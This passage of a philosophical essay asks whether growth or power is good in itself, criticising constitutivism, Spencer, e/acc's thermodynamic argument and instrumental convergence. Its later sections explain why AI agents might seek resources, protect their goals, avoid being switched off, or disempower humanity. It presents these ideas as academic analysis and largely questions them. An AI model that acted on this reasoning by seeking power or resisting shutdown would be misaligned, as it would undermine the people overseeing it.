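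The chess example has a weakness too. People playing chess aim at checkmate because the rules already make it the way to win, so the standard explains the aim, whereas Katsafanas needs the aim to explain the standard. Huddleston points out that we can accept that whatever an action aims at is a standard of success for it without settling whether the aim or the standard comes first. If the standard comes first, constitutivism has not explained where the standard gets its authority.

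One might answer that a person can't intelligibly ask whether she ought to have her most basic drive, just as Spinoza could say that nobody can judge her own striving from outside it. Mills argues this about both philosophers, holding that our many particular desires can go wrong but our basic drive cannot aim at the wrong thing. However, a standard that nobody can fail to meet cannot guide anyone's choices. Katsafanas recognises this difficulty and requires an aim that actions can fulfil to a greater or lesser degree. He must then show why an agent should fulfil it more than she already does.

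### Why be an agent?

Enoch's best-known objection applies to any constitutive aim. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) imagines a "shmagent", a being very much like an agent but without whatever aim is constitutive of agency. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, quotes the reply Enoch has it give Korsgaard: "Perhaps I can't act without aiming at self-constitution, but why should I act?" The shmagent is happy to perform "shmactions" instead of actions.

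Someone who does not care about checkmate can play a game just like chess without trying to win, and we would have to give her a reason from outside the game to persuade her to play real chess. If agency is like this, its standards bind only those who have an independent reason to be agents. Constitutivism could not explain that reason, because it was supposed to derive all such reasons from agency. In Katsafanas's case, the shmagent would say that it does everything people do except seek resistance, and would ask what it is missing.

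Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, any other enterprise a person takes up, including the slightly different game, is itself an exercise of agency. Second, a person who asks whether she should be an agent is weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Even someone considering suicide, who might really give up agency, is using it to decide. So nobody can ask for a reason to be an agent without already being one.

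In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch answers that the shmagent was never meant as a real opponent who could be convicted of hypocrisy. *New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019) explains that the sceptic stands for a problem in our own commitments. Asking in English whether English is worth speaking doesn't settle the question, even though denying in English that anybody can speak it is self-refuting. Ferrero responds by distinguishing a challenge from outside agency, which he thinks nobody can make, from a question that agents can ask about their own agency, which constitutivists must answer in some other way.

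I think Ferrero's reply to the external challenge is right but of limited help to Katsafanas. His defence uses only a very general idea of agency, as the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to reasons and to ask for and give such reasons, and this idea doesn't mention resistance. A person who asks "Why should I seek challenges?" shows that she cares about reasons, but not that she seeks challenges. Evan Tiffany objects more generally that constitutivists defend a minimal sort of agency as inescapable and then derive their norms from a much richer sort. Leffler thinks this begs the question, since a constitutivist may hold that the only relevant sort of agency is rich from the start. That is a fair answer, but Katsafanas then has to show that all action aims at overcoming resistance.

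### Does every action seek resistance?

Huddleston concludes that people sometimes want both a goal and resistance on the way to it, and that a desire for power motivates far more of what they do than most of us suppose. For example, he wants difficulty when he sets a rowing machine to a higher resistance or looks for a squash partner of about his own level. But he sees no reason to extend this to every action, such as sitting on a porch with a glass of iced tea. He is very near-sighted, and he leaves his glasses in the same place every night because he doesn't want to hunt for them in the morning. Nor does he hope that the coffee machine will be broken.

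Katsafanas has two ways of dealing with such cases. The first is to look for small resistances that the agent overcomes. Watching an undemanding sitcom, for example, involves paying attention, staying upright on the couch and resisting the temptation to do something else. But overcoming a resistance is not the same as aiming at it. A pilot may have to fly through clouds without aiming at them, and hardly anyone acts in order to use energy, although every action uses it.

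His other response is that an action in which the agent seeks no resistance may be part of a larger action in which the agent does. Moving a pen across a page is not much of a challenge, but it may be part of writing a difficult paper. Silk objects that this makes the thesis too easy to prove. Almost everyone aims to overcome some difficulty in their lifetime, so if we count a whole life as one large action, everything in it would count as aiming at power, including falling asleep in front of the sitcom.

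Both responses weaken the connection between the aim and what makes something an action. Huddleston proposes that an action is simply behaviour aimed at some goal, where the goal guides the agent and the agent in some way represents it. On this account, making coffee is an action because I am trying to get coffee. A challenge-seeking drive may explain why I want coffee, but Katsafanas would need independent evidence for it, since an ordinary desire explains the behaviour just as well. A reviewer of his later book *The Nietzschean Self* called the claim that all human action aims at overcoming resistance "rather incredible", and it does seem false as a universal claim.

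### What would follow if the argument worked?

Suppose, though, that every action does aim at overcoming resistance. Katsafanas claims that this gives us only *pro tanto* reasons, which count in favour of an act but which other reasons can outweigh. He needs this limit to handle cases like one from Huddleston. Eating as many hot chicken wings as possible in ten minutes may offer more resistance than talking to an old friend, but Huddleston says he has more reason to call the friend. The friendship's value must then come from something other than power. If so, Katsafanas's theory is closer to Frankena's list than to self-expansion ethics.

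Katsafanas tries to give power a special status. He argues that when we act, we aim to approve of our action in full knowledge of its origins. He claims that these origins always include the will to power, so acting commits us to approving of the will to power. He adds that nobody who approves of an aim can justifiably decline to fulfil it as far as possible. Silk doubts several of these steps. A doctor may be glad she chose medicine but regret that she did it to outdo her sister, so one can approve of an action without approving of everything that caused it. A person can also approve of earning money without approving of earning as much as possible.

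Katsafanas also says that other values give us reasons only if they do not conflict with the will to power. Silk finds a contradiction in this, using Katsafanas's own example of someone who could put her hand in a fire. The will to power gives her some reason to do it, because doing so involves resistance, and self-preservation gives her a stronger reason not to. But on Katsafanas's definition the two values conflict, so self-preservation should give her no reason. Silk suggests that Katsafanas could disqualify only values that conflict with the will to power often enough, but which values still give reasons would then depend on where he sets the threshold.

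A more basic difficulty for anyone who hopes to get an ethics of growth out of the argument is that overcoming more resistance doesn't require becoming more capable. Suppose a climber could take an easy route up a cliff with good shoes and a detailed guidebook, but she chooses a harder route with worn-out shoes and no guidebook, and gets to the top. She has done better by Katsafanas's standard because she has overcome more resistance. But the bad equipment made her less capable, and a standard of capability would have favoured bringing the good shoes. The climb may have made her stronger, but Katsafanas's standard would have favoured the harder route even if she had intended to give up climbing the next day.

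A follower of Reginster could reply that an agent who seeks resistance must grow more capable in the long run. The climber will soon find her present routes easy, and the harder ones she then needs will require more skill. This describes many ambitious people well, but growing more capable is only one way to keep finding resistance. A chess master can play without her queen, or take up the violin and be a beginner again. If challenge matters most, an agent with growing powers has some reason to handicap herself.

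Huddleston distinguishes power as overcoming resistance from power as capacities, the features that enable someone to achieve her goals, and from power as dominance, the accurate feeling of having achieved them. He credits Ken Gemes with the example of an omnipotent being who instantly brings about whatever it wishes. This being has unlimited capacities, but it has no power as overcoming because nothing ever resists it. Katsafanas could switch to power as capacities, which is what self-expansion ethics needs. But then he would have to replace the argument from drives, because a drive that needs something to work against gives a person no reason to become so capable that everything is easy.

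### Agents without human drives

Katsafanas rests his claim about drives on facts about human psychology, so its implications for nonhumans are unclear. Animals have recurring drives like hunger, and some of them seem to enjoy difficulty, as when puppies wrestle. But a lion that singles out a lame antelope is not looking for a challenge. Nietzsche applied the will to power to all living things, but that is a biological claim, and the behavior of puppies and lions does not show that every organism seeks resistance.

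Huddleston mentions companies and computer programs as borderline cases of agents. If they do act, they need not seek resistance. A firm may look for the market with the fewest competitors. A chess program may pick the quickest forced win it can find, and its programmers had no need to give it anything like a drive to prolong the game. Such agents may still seek capability, but as a means to their goals.

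A constitutivist could say that something that doesn't aim to overcome resistance isn't really acting. Huddleston finds this very implausible, because we can easily imagine beings that represent goals and let them guide their behaviour without wanting obstacles. The constitutivist could also try to show, by analysing the concept of action, that every possible agent must seek resistance. This would need a new argument, because evidence about what satisfies humans cannot establish what all agents must want.

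## Does the growth of life in nature show that growth is good?

Katsafanas looked for a standard of conduct in the aims of individual agents, while other writers look for one in the history of life as a whole. Life on Earth began with single cells and now includes large animals and industrial societies, and people can easily conclude that they should continue in the same direction. Herbert Spencer built an ethical system on this idea in the nineteenth century, and the founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, have revived it using physics instead of biology.

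### Spencer on the length and breadth of life

Spencer wrote *The Data of Ethics* (1879) to give right and wrong a scientific basis, because he saw moral rules losing their religious authority. He defined conduct as acts adjusted to ends, which includes much of what animals do, and compared species by how well they adjust their acts. A microscopic infusorium swims about at random until it runs into food or something eats it. A cod lays a million eggs so that two may live to breed. An elephant finds food from far off, cools itself in rivers and warns its herd of danger, and it lives much longer. Spencer called conduct like the elephant's more evolved.

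Spencer estimated the quantity of life by multiplying its length by its breadth, which is roughly how much activity a creature carries on at once. He included breadth because a cuttlefish does far more in any given hour than an oyster, even though the oyster may live longer.

Spencer also counted the lives of offspring and of other creatures. A hawk feeds its brood by killing small birds, and Spencer regarded such conduct as imperfectly evolved, since the total amount of life would be greater if each creature could achieve its ends without stopping others from achieving theirs. He concluded that conduct reaches its highest form only in permanently peaceful societies whose members help one another. This gives him an answer to the conqueror that Guyau lacked, because conquest usually reduces the total. But the answer depends on an agent-neutral way of counting, which Spencer didn't find in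 nature, since natural selection can favour a hawk that leaves more descendants whatever happens to the total.

At the end of his second chapter, Spencer says that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative. In the third, he argues that this fits how we ordinarily use the word "good". We call a knife good if it cuts, and a mother good if her care keeps her children healthy in body and mind. In general, he says, we call more evolved conduct good and less evolved conduct bad.

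Spencer then admits that this assumes life is worth living. A pessimist, who thinks life brings more misery than happiness, should condemn whatever prolongs it. Spencer thinks pessimists and optimists agree that life is good only if it brings more pleasant feeling than unpleasant. He compares people who value life-preserving conduct as an ultimate end to a miser who has forgotten that money is for buying things. If he means this, he is not a self-expansion ethicist, because he would value more life only if it brought happiness.

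G. E. Moore doubted that Spencer had decided whether life is good in itself or only for the pleasure it contains. In the chapter *Naturalistic Ethics* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore points out that Spencer considers more evolved conduct better as long as it produces more life and life on the whole contains more pleasure than pain. Suppose one population lives 100 units of life with a surplus of one unit of pleasure in each, and another lives 20 units with a surplus of ten in each. The totals are 100 and 200, so anyone who values only pleasure must prefer the second population. But the first is better by Spencer's two conditions, because it has more life and that life is pleasant on the whole. If those conditions really are enough, Spencer values the quantity of life for its own sake, provided it meets a minimum standard of pleasantness. The passage about the miser suggests instead that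 he assumed life and happiness would increase together.

### The thermodynamic argument

According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, the pseudonymous Twitter user Beff Jezos introduced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022. His real name is Guillaume Verdon. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale describes him as a theoretical physicist who led work on quantum deep learning at Google X and then founded the computing company Extropic. Verdon meant e/acc to oppose both the movement for economic degrowth and the "doomers", who fear that AI will end in catastrophe. The word "accelerationism" is older than e/acc. Verdon credits the philosopher Nick Land's founding text with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The wider dispute over the term produced a series of manifestos, a period that e-flux (2025) described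 as brief and already over.

Verdon's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is a list of short points, and its argument uses two terms from physics. Free energy is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sunlight or petrol. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of matter fit a given description, and it rises when free energy turns into waste heat. The main steps are these:

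1. Life arose through dissipative adaptation, a process in which matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings and preserve and copy its own form.
2. The universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy.
3. Evolution is a special case of this tendency, and intelligence is a version of it that works on shorter timescales.
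4. Companies, states and markets continue the same process, with capitalism directing resources towards the maintenance and growth of civilisation.
5. People should help this process to speed up and should not try to slow it down.

Verdon describes the last step as following the "will of the universe", or as "leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations". In the second step, matter turns free energy into entropy, but when Verdon states the movement's aim, civilisations turn free energy into "utility". Something can be very good at producing entropy, as a bonfire is, without being a civilisation.

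He supports the policy side of the argument with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. He infers that regulators who suppress variety in an economy slow its progress, and that markets should be free to find the uses of any new technology. But fitness in biology means success in leaving descendants. A company can spread through a market by selling cigarettes, so even if the theorem applies to companies, it predicts more of whatever spreads, whether or not it is useful to anyone.

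### What England's equations establish

The physicist Jeremy England developed the idea of dissipative adaptation, and Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, give the derivation that e/acc relies on. They consider a collection of particles in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature, while something outside, such as a varying electric field, does work on it. They start from a relation that the physicist G. E. Crooks had published in 1999. For any path that the particles might follow,

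P(path) / P(reversed path) = e^(Q/kT)

where Q is the heat that the path releases into the surroundings, T is their temperature and k is a constant of nature. Billiard balls that roll to a stop warm the cloth slightly. For the scene to run backwards, the atoms of the cloth would have to return that heat to the balls in exactly the right pushes. The more heat the balls have given up, the less likely this is.

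Perunov and colleagues then compare two outcomes, 1 and 2, that could develop from the same starting point. After some approximations, they arrive at

ln(P₁/P₂) = ln(Ω₁/Ω₂) + ln(R₁/R₂) + (Ψ₁ − Ψ₂) − (Φ₁ − Φ₂)

- Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements belong to the outcome.
- R is the probability of going back along the likely paths in the same time. It is high when few barriers separate the outcome from the start.
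- Ψ is the average heat released on the way, divided by kT.
- Φ corrects for how much that heat varies from path to path.

If two outcomes have the same Ω, R and Φ, the one whose formation released more heat is more likely, by a factor that grows exponentially with the extra heat. This part of e/acc's second step is true, but only when everything else is equal. Suppose two outcomes differ only in Ψ and R. If the first releases three more units of heat but is harder to reach, so that ln(R₁/R₂) is −5, the right-hand side is −2, and the first outcome is about seven times less likely than the second.

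The physicists give two reasons to doubt that the exact version of their equation is useful. Calculating the chances of reversal requires knowing the rates of every possible transition in the system, and anyone who knew those could just simulate the system instead. The averages also depend on events too rare for anyone to measure. The physicists deal with the second problem by averaging only over likely paths, but the reversal term remains, and it may contain most of what distinguishes a pond that will produce life from one that won't.

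In *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, Marsh (2022) calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" and reports an anonymous referee's objection that the Crooks relation compares a path with its own reverse. The relation implies that matter which has absorbed work and released it as heat will rarely go back the way it came. It doesn't imply that the matter was more likely to take this path than a completely different one from the same start.

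The theory also concerns a system's past more than its future. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) summarises it as the claim that the likeliest and most lasting states tend to be those "with a history of exceptionally high work absorption" followed by the release of heat. A football kicked over a high wall took a lot of energy to get there, lost that energy in bouncing, and won't come back by itself, but it is no better at absorbing kicks than it was before. Marsh reports that Kachman, Owen and England simulated a simple made-up chemistry in which high absorption of work drove irreversible changes, and the resulting states were worse at absorbing work than the earlier ones. Verdon's argument requires systems that keep getting better at capturing energy, but the theory does not guarantee any further improvement.

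### Why dissipation does not predict intelligence

The LessWrong forum essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's mathematics and examines whether it supports e/acc's conclusions. The mathematics cannot apply to the universe as a whole, because the equations require an outside source that does work on the system, and the universe has no such source that we know of. A planet lit by a star meets the conditions, so the argument is most likely to hold there.

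Yet life makes little difference to the total energy a planet dissipates. Sunlight that falls on bare soil becomes heat at once. If it falls on a leaf, some of its energy is stored in sugar and becomes heat later, when the tree or something that eats the tree burns the sugar. Over a long period, the two patches of ground dissipate about the same amount, though the comparison is rough because plants change how much light the ground reflects. According to the essay, Mercury, which is smaller than Earth but much closer to the Sun, receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total as Earth does. Mercury has no life, so a large flow of energy is not enough to produce it. Life also depends on chemistry, temperature and other details that the general argument leaves out.

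Life is also not the best way to produce entropy. The essay finds that nutrients falling into any realistic stellar black hole produce more entropy than any number of generations of bacteria could by growing on them. Even if the universe had a will to maximise entropy, putting matter into black holes would serve that will better than founding startups.

Verdon could answer that intelligence releases free energy that would otherwise stay stored. This is partly true, since nobody would have split uranium in reactors without physicists. But it only describes what an intelligent species can do once it exists, and Verdon's argument depends on physics making such species likely in the first place. Intelligence can also reduce dissipation, as when an engineer insulates a house so that it needs half the fuel. Whether people use the savings to build more houses depends on what they want, which the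 equations don't include.

Natural selection explains intelligence better than thermodynamics does, but it has no fixed direction either. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley pointed out in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that the "fittest" are only those best suited to present conditions. If the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that colour snow red. Moore similarly argued against Spencer that natural selection is a law, in that certain results always follow from certain conditions, but that progress from lower to higher happened only while conditions were right. Under other conditions, the same law would produce decline. The thermodynamic argument would avoid this objection if, as it claims, a deeper law set the direction. If physics does not supply that law, Moore's point applies to e/acc as much as to Spencer.

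### Should we assist a natural tendency?

Even if the physics were sound and matter did tend towards ever greater and smarter civilisations, the fifth step would not follow, because it contains a "should" and the four steps before it only describe what happens. Moore called the mistake of identifying goodness with a natural fact of this kind the naturalistic fallacy. He accused Spencer of committing it in his second chapter, where Spencer shows at most that some conduct is more evolved and then writes as if he had shown that it is better. Moore thought Guyau was an even clearer case. The physicist John Tyndall, a predecessor of e/acc, had recommended that people "conform to the laws of matter", which Moore said simply replaces ethics with physics.

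The objection to e/acc is that the existence of a tendency is not a reason to side with it. This objection doesn't depend on Moore's disputed argument about the meaning of the word "good".

When doctors use an antibiotic heavily, bacteria that can survive it tend to multiply and spread to new patients. This is adaptation by natural selection, which Verdon regards as a special case of the universe's bias, and it makes the bacteria more capable. Nobody thinks hospitals should encourage it. A supporter of e/acc would presumably reply that resistant bacteria kill people and so hold back the growth of civilisation, which matters more. Most of us would agree, but this ranks one kind of growth above another, and natural selection, which produced both bacteria and people, provides no such ranking. The supporter must therefore have a reason for preferring civilisation that doesn't come from physics.

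Calling this tendency the "will of the universe" raises another problem. If it were as strong as gravity, it would need no help and no one could stop it. But e/acc supporters fear that people will slow it down, and if people can, it is one influence among many and they have to decide whether to support it.

Huxley denied that nature gives any guidance here, since immoral feelings evolved just as moral ones did. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist", he wrote. He also claimed that ethical progress depends on "combating" the cosmic process, his name for competition and selection in nature. In the struggle for existence, the strong and self-assertive push the weak aside, whereas morality requires people to restrain themselves and help others, with the aim of "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". Huxley was attacking the individualists of his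 day, who thought that the struggle would improve society as it had improved plants and animals. Verdon's preference for competition among companies and states over control from above is open to the same attack. Spencer's ideal is much less vulnerable, since he too thought that the highest conduct was peaceful and cooperative.

Critics soon objected that Huxley had drawn the line between nature and morality too sharply. The Spectator argued in May 1893 that evolution produces moral obligation as much as it shapes a falcon's beak, and that Huxley must have meant "modifying" when he wrote "combating". The philosopher John Dewey, in his own *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), found expressions in the lecture showing that Huxley did not hold strictly to the opposition. The critics were probably right that conscience is as natural as greed. This weakens Huxley's claim that morality must always oppose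 nature, but it strengthens the point about the thief, because if the impulse to steal and the impulse to forbid stealing are both natural, we can't use nature to decide which to follow.

### Growth as evidence of value, or as its condition

A defender of the argument from nature need not claim that a thing is good *because* nature tends towards it. Moore himself listed ways to connect evolution with ethics without fallacy. One can hold that evolution has in fact been progress, or that more evolved conduct is a reliable sign of better conduct, even though being more evolved is not the same as being better. Spencer's argument is best read in the second way, where happiness is the good and growth is evidence of it.

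However, we can trust a sign only if we have checked it against what it is a sign of. A doctor can treat fever as evidence of infection because other tests have confirmed the connection. To treat growth as evidence of value, we would need an independent idea of what is valuable and a survey showing that growth and value usually occur together. The survey would give mixed results. For example, the evolution of nervous systems made both music and toothache possible. Moore also remarks that once we had settled what is good and how much each good thing is worth, we would hardly need to look to evolution to learn how to get more of it.

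A defender may say instead that everything else that matters depends on growth. Without living things there would be no pleasure, friendship or knowledge, and without some growth there would be no living things. This is true, but it shows only that some growth is necessary, not how much. A concert needs oxygen, but doubling the oxygen in the hall would not improve the music. Pain and cruelty also depend on life, so life is not good merely because good things depend on it. On this defence, growth matters because of what it makes possible, which is a much more modest claim than that growth is the basic good.

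E/acc's founders have sometimes made this more modest claim. Verdon tells critics who want to slow technology down that trying to hold civilisation in its present state is a recipe for catastrophe. He adds that most free energy lies beyond our solar system, so life and intelligence need to reach it in order to last. Someone who already values life and intelligence could accept this without believing that the universe has a will. It is also close to the third use of evolution that Moore allows, which is to learn what we can achieve and how. Physics would then be part of the argument, but not the reason for valuing life and intelligence.

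At other times they write as if growth alone made something good. Mother Jones quotes Verdon, under his pseudonym, calling charity a waste because it is not a "self-sustaining/growing organism like a corporation". By that standard, a charity that wiped out a disease and then closed would be worse than a firm that kept growing by selling a mediocre treatment for it. The magazine also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who defends putting money into technology by arguing that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". He may be wrong about markets, but he justifies growth by what it does for people.

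Verdon does not insist that the future belong to biological creatures, and he compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. He also responds to the worry that growth might produce "zombies", his word for machines that are highly intelligent but feel nothing. He says there is no need to fear them, because conscious intelligence will have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage. This claim rests on his assumption, for which he gives no evidence, that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. England's equations do not distinguish a system that feels from one that doesn't if both release the same heat in the same way. Verdon's reply is also odd for someone who bases everything on growth, because if a universe full of growing zombies would be a disappointment, then growth is not what makes the future worth having.

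## If more power helps with almost any goal, is power good in itself?

Verdon's more modest argument is that life and intelligence need growth to last. Other writers have made a broader argument that doesn't assume anybody values life or intelligence. More power usually helps an agent get more of whatever it wants, so power looks useful to a missionary, a poisoner and a machine alike. In 2008 the blogger Roko Mijic concluded that people should value such universally useful things for their own sake.

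### Why agents with different goals need the same things

In the same year, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would show "basic drives". They would protect themselves, guard their goals from tampering, acquire resources and use them efficiently. A chess program and a program that tries to raise a company's share price have very different goals, but both would do better with more computing power. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics.

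Bostrom stated the idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*. He calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Survival is an example, because an agent with a goal for next year can usually do more to achieve that goal if the agent still exists then, even if it doesn't care about existing.

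Bostrom allows exceptions. A program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as some copy keeps the goal. An agent might also deliberately change its goal, for instance by coming to value keeping its promises so that others will trust it in a bargain. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) goes further and argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

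He also thinks "drive" is a misleading word. Most people file their tax returns because failing to do so would get in the way of many other things they want, but nobody says they have a drive to file. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that these so-called drives and instrumental goals are just actions. One of his examples is a chess machine that takes apart our infrastructure, and even our bodies, to build itself larger circuits. The machine's only goal throughout is to play chess as well as possible, and the circuits are a means to that goal.

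### Counting the goals that power serves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this idea. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities that each action leads to other states. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

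They define the power of a state *s* as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- R(s) is the reward for being in *s*. Turner and colleagues subtract it because the agent can't do anything about where it starts.
- V* is the greatest total reward that the agent can expect from *s* onwards.
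- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later rewards count. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.
- E is the average over reward functions.

Suppose the rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent must stay forever, has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, its power is 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

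An example shows why keeping options open is best under most reward functions. Suppose there are four outcomes, A, B, C and D. Going right keeps A, B and C reachable, and going left leads only to D. We draw a reward for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four are on the right. Going right is therefore best for three quarters of reward functions, whatever the shape of the distribution.

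Turner and colleagues define "most" without drawing rewards at random. They start with a reward function and count the ways of reassigning its values to the outcomes. For example, if a reward function gives 10 to D, 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C, there are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four outcomes. Going left is best in the six that give 10 to D, and going right is best in the other 18. They prove a more general result for cases where the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, once the states are relabelled. Given some further conditions on how the states connect, at least as many reassignments of any reward function favour the action with more futures as favour the other.

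Few environments have exactly this symmetry. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for agents that maximize only their average reward in the long run. For these agents, it is enough to compare the states they could end up in. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore make it best not to die immediately, even though most of them have nothing to do with Pac-Man's scoring. Being switched off also leaves an agent with no other states to reach, so most reward functions give it a reason to avoid that too.

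The theorems do not show that power is good in itself. None of the reward functions has to reward power. An agent in the four-outcome example that goes right because it wants A loses nothing if B and C disappear once it has reached A. The extra options were valuable to an observer who didn't know what the agent wanted, or to an agent that might change its mind.

We also learn little about an agent whose goal we know by counting reward functions. Someone who wants D should go left, even though 18 reassignments of her rewards would send her right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions rather than picking them at random, but add that it may be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. Their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments, and learned policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal.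 Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because their measure of power is an average, which a few very large rewards can raise even when going elsewhere is optimal for most reward functions.

### When more options do not help

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent called Sia whose desires we pick at random. He finds that instrumental rationality biases her towards leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires and choosing actions that allow more choices later. The first and third biases can conflict. An action that allows more choices later is part of more of her possible plans, which counts in its favour, but it also makes her future less predictable, which counts against it. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in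 a particular decision.

Gallow also warns against making the thesis true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without trade-offs, more of it is always useful, but we have learned nothing about armies or bank balances, which do involve trade-offs. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument also needs an account of what promoting a goal means. For example, building a second factory may raise a paperclip maker's output compared with doing nothing, but lower it compared with running the first factory well.

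Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, avoids the circular definition by measuring power without mentioning the agent's goals. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, as more money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. This is a real kind of instrumental convergence, but Tarsney admits that few actual choices are like this, because most actions rule out something that another action would have left possible.

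So he tries a looser comparison that ignores *which* outcomes an agent can bring about. Going up in the table below gives an agent one lottery, and going down gives it a choice between two.

| Option | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going up gives the agent one lottery. Going down gives it the same lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, plus an additional one, so on this comparison going down gives the agent more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will still go up, and one that prefers outcome 2 will go down. If goals are random, the two choices are equally likely. The additional lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

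Tarsney concludes that the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal has some truth but may not help much with predictions, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. He thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent that can bring about almost anything has hardly any lotteries left to give up.

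An agent may not pursue power even when it would help. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He uses the example to argue that the usual defences of instrumental convergence don't show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. The example also matters for ethics, because Thorstad can accept that money is useful for nearly everything and still let his other values limit what he will do to get it.

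### Roko Mijic's universal instrumental values

Mijic thought power had a special moral standing because it is universally useful. He proposed adopting as final values whatever nearly all agents would seek as means, and called these "universal instrumental values". (Richard Hollerith had been working on a related idea called "goal system zero".) Mijic believed the result was more objective than a list like Frankena's, which includes friendship and beauty only because humans happen to care about them.

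Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, replied in his August 2008 essay "Invisible Frameworks". He first pointed out that no action is universal, because for any button there could be a mind whose only aim is not to press it. He set this objection aside, since most possible minds would probably press a button that gave them free energy. He concentrated instead on what happens to a means when we stop asking what it is for.

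A person finds that driving gets her to the chocolate shop and to dinner parties. She notices that almost every intelligent agent needs to travel, so she makes travel a final value and starts driving around without a destination. Yudkowsky calls this losing one's purpose. He suspected that Mijic had missed the problem by considering only attractive examples, such as creativity. In the comments, Marcello suggested a harsher example, that an agent would often find it useful to destroy every agent with different goals. Another reader answered that wars use up a lot of resources and that most agents have better things to do, which is true but depends on how strong the other agents are. If Mijic wanted to make creativity a final value but not driving or killing, he needed a reason unrelated to their usefulness.

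Yudkowsky also accused Mijic of counting value twice. In the example of the man whose sister has pneumonia, giving her penicillin scored 0.9 because that was her chance of living. Suppose a new drug would raise her chance to 0.95, but the man also values penicillin at 0.2 for its own sake. He then counts penicillin once for its effect and again for its own sake, which gives it a score of 1.1 against 0.95 for the new drug. He gives her penicillin, and she is more likely to die. Mijic wanted to derive all final values from universal usefulness, so he could avoid counting twice by assigning no final value to the sister's life. But then his final values would include penicillin, or whatever turned out to be useful enough, and no longer include the outcome that made it useful.

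Yudkowsky's main criticism concerned objectivity. Once we decide which possible agents to include and how to classify their actions, "How many agents seek this as a means?" has a single answer that doesn't depend on who asks. "How much health is there in this region?" does too, if we define health precisely. So having a single answer doesn't favour Mijic's values over Frankena's, and we still need a reason to care about the answer.

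Yudkowsky illustrated this with his Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures that care only about making heaps with a prime number of pebbles. If one of them admires a heap of 91, another can refute it by saying "13 and 7!", because 13 times 7 is 91. Pebblesorters would find this conclusive, but Mijic would ask why anyone should care whether a heap is prime. A machine that wants only paperclips could similarly agree that most agents find travel useful and ask why that should change what it values. Mijic's argument persuades only people who already think a value is better if more agents share it.

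Mijic protested that Yudkowsky was setting an impossible test. If a moral theory is objectively right only when every possible mind accepts it, no theory is right, because one can build a machine that always answers "I disagree". This is a fair objection to the test, and Yudkowsky himself didn't think a value had to persuade every mind to be right. But Mijic had recommended his values because they were universal, so it was reasonable to point out that his reason for adopting them was not universal.

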